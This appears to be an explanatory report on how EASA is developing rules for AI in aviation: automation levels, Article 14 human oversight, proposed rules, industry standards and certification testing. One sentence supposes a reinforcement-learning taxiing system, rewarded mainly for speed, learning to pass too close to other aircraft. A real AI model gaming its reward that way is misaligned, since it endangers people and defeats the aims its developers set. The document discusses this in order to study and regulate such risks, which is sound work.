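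Academics at these events were cautious about how well the models themselves could be explained. In his keynote in May 2023, Asher, a research director at the Toulouse AI institute ANITI, said that methods based on formal logic offer provable guarantees and strong interpretability but are difficult to extend to large models. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were particularly hard to explain, even with statistical tools such as heat maps. He saw more promise in counterfactual explanations, which describe what change in the input would have changed the output. For example, the taxi system might report that it would have stopped if the clearance had included the words "hold short". Such an explanation is easy to understand, but it covers only one decision and can't be used to predict how the system will respond to the next clearance.

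Yann Pequignot of Université Laval, who spoke on the same ICAO panel as Soudain, warned that a model's behaviour becomes uncertain when conditions differ a little from its training data, and unpredictable when they differ a lot. He concluded that questions about robustness and explainability were "hard to answer reliably in general", but more manageable for a clearly specified task with good data and expert knowledge. This supports EASA's insistence on a defined operational design domain, and suggests that a method that works for one application may not work for another.

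### The consultation on Issue 02

EASA (2023) published the proposed Issue 02 on 24 February 2023 and, according to its announcement, allowed ten weeks for comments. In the Open Session deck, Soudain reported 900 comments from 34 stakeholders. Industry accounted for 49%, academia and research for 21%, authorities for 15%, air navigation service providers for 10%, airlines for 4% and airports for 1%. These must be shares of the comments, because one stakeholder out of 34 would be about 3%, more than the airports' 1%. Industry therefore sent roughly 440 comments and airports about nine.

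EASA accepted 21% of the comments, partially accepted 22% and rejected 13%. It marked the remaining 44% as "noted", with a clarification. The large share of clarifications suggests that many readers had found the draft unclear. In its summary, EASA sorted the comments into twelve topics, including learning assurance, human factors and classification, but did not include individual objections and replies.

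Marc Baumgartner, of the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, objected to the classification at the 2023 conference. He argued for a new definition of automation levels, without a scale, that would describe how people and technology achieve each function together. In 2024 Peter Hecker, who chairs EASA's scientific committee, defended the agency's levels after his task force had compared them with schemes for cars, trains, drones and medicine. He said the other schemes did not match easily, while EASA's had clear boundaries and could be mapped to any of them. That is a good reason to prefer EASA's scale to the others, but it doesn't address Baumgartner's objection to using a scale.

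### Adaptive systems, autonomy and Article 14

EASA's answer to the last of Soudain's concerns, adaptivity, was the least developed. Monitoring and data recording can detect drift in a system's performance, but they don't show that a model is still safe after it has changed itself. The industry standard in preparation covered only supervised learning before deployment. The FAA also thought it was too early to consider AI that keeps learning in operation.

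Full autonomy was even further away. In May 2023, the last AI level on the slides for Leroy's talk was "3C?". A year later, Soudain's slides listed autonomous AI as "Level 3C or 4", also with a question mark. He described it as future work, if it was "considered acceptable for High Risk AI in aviation" under Article 14 of the AI Act.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. André explained that AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, including aviation law, and the product needs independent assessment. The article does not bind aircraft makers directly, but the EU must take it into account when it writes aviation rules. The question mark therefore concerns the law as well as the technology, because even if engineers could show that an autonomous system was safe, EASA might be unable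 to propose a rule allowing it to operate without human oversight.

It is less clear why the question mark starts only after Level 3B, since a 3B system already acts with no user involved. Perhaps this is because people still set a 3B system's goal, while an autonomous system could change its goal or operating conditions. Hecker thought that EASA still needed to distinguish advanced automation from autonomy, and that even Levels 3A and 3B had to be reconciled with Article 14. He suggested that the article's third paragraph might help reconcile them, because it allows the form of oversight to depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context. Oversight of a 3B drone might then consist of limits set before the flight and checks built into the aircraft, though it is debatable whether that would count as effective oversight by a person.

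## Late 2024 to 2026: from guidance to proposed rules

At a conference in Toulouse on 17 October 2024, Soudain said, in Dubois's paraphrase, that EASA had set a framework enabling the certification of a Level 1 system in 2025. This is weaker than the article's headline, "EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year", because the framework could allow an approval that no company was ready to obtain. The framework was presumably Issue 02 of the concept paper, since EASA had not yet proposed any rules on AI and the industry standard was still a draft.

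It is uncertain whether EASA had approved such a system by December 2026, but it seems unlikely. In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA listed its recent work on AI, including two issues of the concept paper, the proposed rules, a research project and a survey. It named no approved system, though one would have been an excellent example for that audience, and it described assistance to aircrew as something "being explored". The omission does not prove that there was no approval, and the approval of a minor component might have attracted little notice.

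### Soudain's appearances in 2025 and 2026

Besides his status talk at the AI Days of August 2025, Soudain moderated an hour-long panel on AI tools and gave the wrap-up talk on next steps, according to the agenda from EASA (2025). His colleagues presented the details: François Triboulet on AI assurance, Renee Pelchen-Medwed on human factors and Ines Berlenga on ethics. Giovanni Cima, the project manager for RMT.0742, gave the update on the rules, so the unnamed "rulemaking manager for AI" at the 2026 conference was probably Cima or a successor, not Soudain. The event page from EASA (2025) links to recordings and slides of the 2025 talks.

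Soudain's panel was about tools that companies such as airlines and maintenance firms use in their approved work. Earlier that day, the Lufthansa Group had presented a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model. Such a tool is not part of the aircraft, but a mechanic may act on its output. EASA's 2026 paper proposed that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Under the proposal, a company that relies on the output without that check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

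For example, a mechanic might test every possible cause of a fault and use the assistant only to decide where to start. But if the mechanic skips the causes that the assistant ranks as unlikely, the company is relying on the ranking. Mechanics could start skipping causes as they come to trust the assistant, so the company would have to keep checking how they use it.

The Göttingen panel took place at a symposium on 17 and 18 November 2025, a week after EASA published its first proposed rules. Soudain's fellow panellists were Burak Ata of the defence company Helsing, Konstantin Dmitriev of the Technical University of Munich and Umut Durak of the German Aerospace Center. The moderators, Torens and Nagarajan, planned questions about gaps in the existing standards, work on new standards, safety monitoring, operational design domains, and the views of researchers and industry, but the programme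 note doesn't include the panellists' answers.

3AF, a French aerospace society, lists a session by Soudain on the afternoon of 16 April 2026 in its programme for the Entretiens de Toulouse. The session's title translates as "EASA's guidelines on AI: towards a first regulation". The programme dates from October 2025, so it shows what was planned but doesn't record what he said.

A Flight Safety Foundation forum on 30 June 2026 included a talk on the roadmap's status and EASA's "rulemaking priorities". The foundation's agenda, *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), lists no speaker for the talk, but a copy of the programme on another website names Soudain.

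### The ethics survey

EASA published its ethics survey just before the 2025 conference. It presented aviation professionals with eight hypothetical uses of AI and measured their comfort, trust and acceptance. In its press release, EASA (2025) reported an average acceptance of 4.4 out of 7, which it called "cautious optimism". About two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario. Their main concerns were AI's performance limits, data protection, accountability and safety. They also feared losing skills, and a strong majority wanted robust regulation and supervision.

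If the scale ran from 1 to 7, its midpoint was 4, so the average was only slightly better than neutral. The two-thirds figure is more informative when combined with the rejection rates of 20%, 34% and 49% for three of the scenarios. If people's answers to those three had been independent of one another, the share rejecting at least one of them would have been

1 − (0.80 × 0.66 × 0.51) ≈ 0.73

The actual share for all eight scenarios was lower than this, so the same people must have tended to reject several. About a third rejected none. EASA therefore probably could not satisfy the sceptics by dropping only one or two unpopular applications.

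Soudain said in the release that "trust is critical" and that the survey showed the need for "a balanced regulatory framework" that keeps citizens safe while fostering innovation and competitiveness. The respondents' wish for strong oversight supports the emphasis on safety. Competitiveness is not among the findings in the release and seems to be the agency's own aim.

### Two proposals

RMT.0742 is EASA's task of turning the guidance into rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts. EASA first writes a general framework in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, then the accompanying means of compliance and guidance. It then adapts the rules of the aviation domains named in Article 108 of the Act, and finally those of other domains, such as aerodromes. The list of regulations to amend has 17 entries, including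 those on aircraft design, air traffic controllers' licences and ground handling.

EASA is doing this through two proposals. The first, NPA 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025 and contains the general requirements. EASA calls them "detailed specifications", which are technical standards that the agency can adopt by its own decision. The second proposal will connect them to the regulations for each domain. Until then, companies can read what EASA means by trustworthy AI, but the rules under which they seek approval will not refer to these specifications.

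The schedule has been slipping. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the consultation would last three months, which would have ended it in February. According to AVweb, comments closed in March, and EASA had still not published its responses in September. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that the second proposal would follow in 2026. AVweb still described it as future work in September, which left little time to publish it that year.

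### What the first proposal would require

NPA 2025-07 covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). EASA's statements in *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article on the proposal, give a rough idea of what a company would have to do for a cockpit display that outlines the runway.

The company would classify the system by its authority and by how much harm a failure could do. It would then assess the risks before applying for authorisation. According to the regulatory team at CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, this assessment must cover traditional failures and hazards specific to AI. The applicant would also define the conditions in which the display is meant to work and show that its training, validation and test images represent them. It would need traceable data, independent datasets and quality controls.

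Next, the company would provide evidence of performance and robustness, and explanations that let pilots understand the system's limits. After approval, it would track measurable indicators, look for deviations and keep records for investigators. The explanations matter more for a Level 2 system, such as Boeing's automatic taxi system, because the crew may have to intervene after the system has acted.

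EASA told Halldale that it was deliberately starting with limits on how critical an AI system may be. For now, the proposal also forbids systems that keep learning during operation, the last of the seven concerns in Soudain's 2024 slides. If the runway detector performs badly at a new airport, its developers must retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process.

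Most of this will be familiar to readers of Issue 02, because the terms of reference base the whole task on it. The main change is in legal status, since companies could treat the concept paper as advice.

### Pilots and training schools

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority". It warned against any rules that could seem to give an AI system even limited operational authority in a safety-critical setting. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such uses, and wants AI to meet the same standards as every other aviation system.

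The demand about authority conflicts with Level 2 itself, which lets the system make some decisions, so better explanations would not remove the disagreement. The demand for equal standards is harder to interpret. EASA agrees if it means an equal level of safety, but requiring the same method, tracing each requirement to lines of code, would exclude neural networks altogether.

In the same article, EASA presents explainability and human-centred design as ways to ensure that operators understand a system's limits and can intervene safely. This only partly answers the black-box objection, because a pilot can know when to distrust a network even if nobody knows how it works inside. The ECA's concern that an AI system may invent an answer outside its operating conditions is easier to address. Developers can add a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs, although the monitor will also make mistakes.

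The pilots also want control over the data they generate. The ECA asks for collective consent, a ban on commercial use by manufacturers and collective compensation for any lasting commercial value. EASA's statements cover data quality and traceability, bias and fairness, but not payment or ownership.

Bias matters particularly in pilot training, where a model might assess students. If developers train it on instructors' past grades, it will learn any unfair habits in them, and testing it against more grades from the same instructors will not reveal the problem. EASA says its proposal puts "a strong emphasis" on managing bias, especially where personal data are involved. Waller's slides link the agency's objective on unfair bias to the AI Act's article on data governance. A school would still need a measure of flying skill that does not depend on those instructors, and it isn't obvious where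 to get one.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, advised training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 for now. He pointed to the penalties under EU data protection law and to the AI Act's requirement that staff understand AI. He also said EASA expects no Level 2 or 3A approvals before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050. If he is right, the agency is writing rules for human-AI teaming about a decade before it expects to use them.

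### The industry standard and the United States

Engineers will also need an accepted way to show that their systems meet the rules. For machine learning, this is meant to be ED-324/ARP6983, the standard from the joint working group in which Soudain represents EASA. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running neural networks, reports that EASA is expected to recognise the standard as a means of compliance.

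At an FAA meeting in August 2025, the working group described the seventh draft of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Developers begin with the usual assessment of what would happen if each function failed. If the result calls for an assurance level above C, they cannot use the standard. A display that outlines the runway for a pilot who can already see it might qualify, but a detector that guides the aircraft to the ground in fog almost certainly would not, because an error could cause a crash.

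The draft puts the model and the data processing it needs into a "machine learning constituent", which engineers treat as a single unit for assurance. They can then apply the existing standards to the rest of the aircraft. According to the slides, a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Yet the slides also equate safety in machine learning with reaching performance thresholds and accepting some errors. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model's errors stay within an agreed limit. Someone still has to justify that limit, which is the problem EASA's generalisation guarantees were meant to solve.

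The standard is also late. The first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced the European consultation on the draft, which opened that August. The group aimed to publish in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, later gave a target of 31 December 2026 and still listed the document as a draft. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

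A shared standard would especially help companies that sell in both Europe and the United States. Warwick, in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation*, wrote that the two sides struggle to harmonise their aviation regulations because they make rules so differently. If both authorities accepted ED-324/ARP6983, a manufacturer could prepare one set of evidence on how it trained and tested a model. It might still need separate arguments about the crew, because the standard's first issue leaves out human factors. The authorities also differ on human factors, since EASA has built a category around human-AI teaming while the FAA prefers to treat AI as a tool.

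### Whether tests can meet the objectives

Some researchers accept EASA's aims but see difficulties in meeting them. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) notes that applicants must show there are no safety gaps anywhere in the operational design domain, and calls proving this "a significant engineering hurdle" when the domain has many dimensions.

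A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, shows why. Suppose the team uses EASA's method of dividing the domain into boxes, and the runway detector's domain has a million of them, all equally common in service. If the team collects images at random, it will need about 14.4 million on average before every box contains at least one, because the last few empty boxes take so long to fill. One image says little about a box. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate within a single box is below 1%, the team needs n error-free independent images, where

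0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

That comes to about 300 million images for all the boxes together. Developers can reduce the number by arguing that neighbouring boxes behave alike, but that assumption may not hold for a neural network.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a review of certification methods that found none sufficient at every level of criticality. Mathematical verification, monitoring in operation and limits on the system's architecture each meet only some of the objectives. The paper also says that ML teams' repeated cycles of data collection and training conflict with aviation standards, which expect documents and approvals at fixed stages. It mentions proposals to supplement the V-shaped process with faster, more continuous development. This could make retraining easier, but every new model would still need new evidence.

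### Reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3

EASA published the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) called it the last concept paper planned under Roadmap 2.0. Issue 03 adds two kinds of AI that the first proposed rules do not cover.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, and receives rewards for good results. There may be no labelled right answers to check, so developers have to justify their choice of simulated situations and rewards. For instance, a taxiing system rewarded mainly for speed might learn to pass too close to other aircraft. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. People can read each rule but may not foresee what follows from thousands of them together.

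mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post on the opening chapters, gives a fuller account of the 239-page document. According to the post, EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning or reasoning system and aims instead for bounded and managed uncertainty. Developers declare the conditions the system can handle and add safeguards for the rest. The guidance also allows a cautious use of ready-made large language models, with strict limits on how critical their task may be.

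Under a new idea called "net safety benefit", EASA would give credit for accidents that an AI system prevents. If a system clearly makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. A function that would otherwise need level B might then need only C, the highest level that the draft industry standard covers. But showing a net benefit takes reliable evidence about the system's errors, and a lower assurance level requires less of that evidence. EASA would also consider evidence from "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights to gather data. This could reveal common errors, but rare ones would take a very long time to appear.

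Level 3 again raises the question of human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act. For Level 3A, EASA proposes remote oversight, in which a person steps in when the system raises an alert. This works only for problems the system can detect and leaves the person little time to understand the situation. For operations with no human user present, EASA proposes delegated oversight, in which an independent system takes the place of a human supervisor.

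Delegated oversight is most convincing when the check is simple. Conventional software can detect when a delivery drone has left its permitted area and make it land. To judge whether the drone's camera has missed a person on the landing pad, the overseer would also have to detect the person, probably with another neural network that needs its own assurance. One could also object on legal grounds that an overseer that imitates a human is not a human. EASA could reply that people designed the overseer and set the limits, but then human oversight would happen largely before the flight.

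The products on show at the AI Days of September 2026 were more modest. EASA had selected ten finalists from 50 entries for its AI Olympics competition, and AVweb described three: a tool that helps flight crews compare their options, one that analyses safety reports and one that helps engineers with certification paperwork. Kairós Aeroespacial, which makes the cockpit tool, stressed that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".
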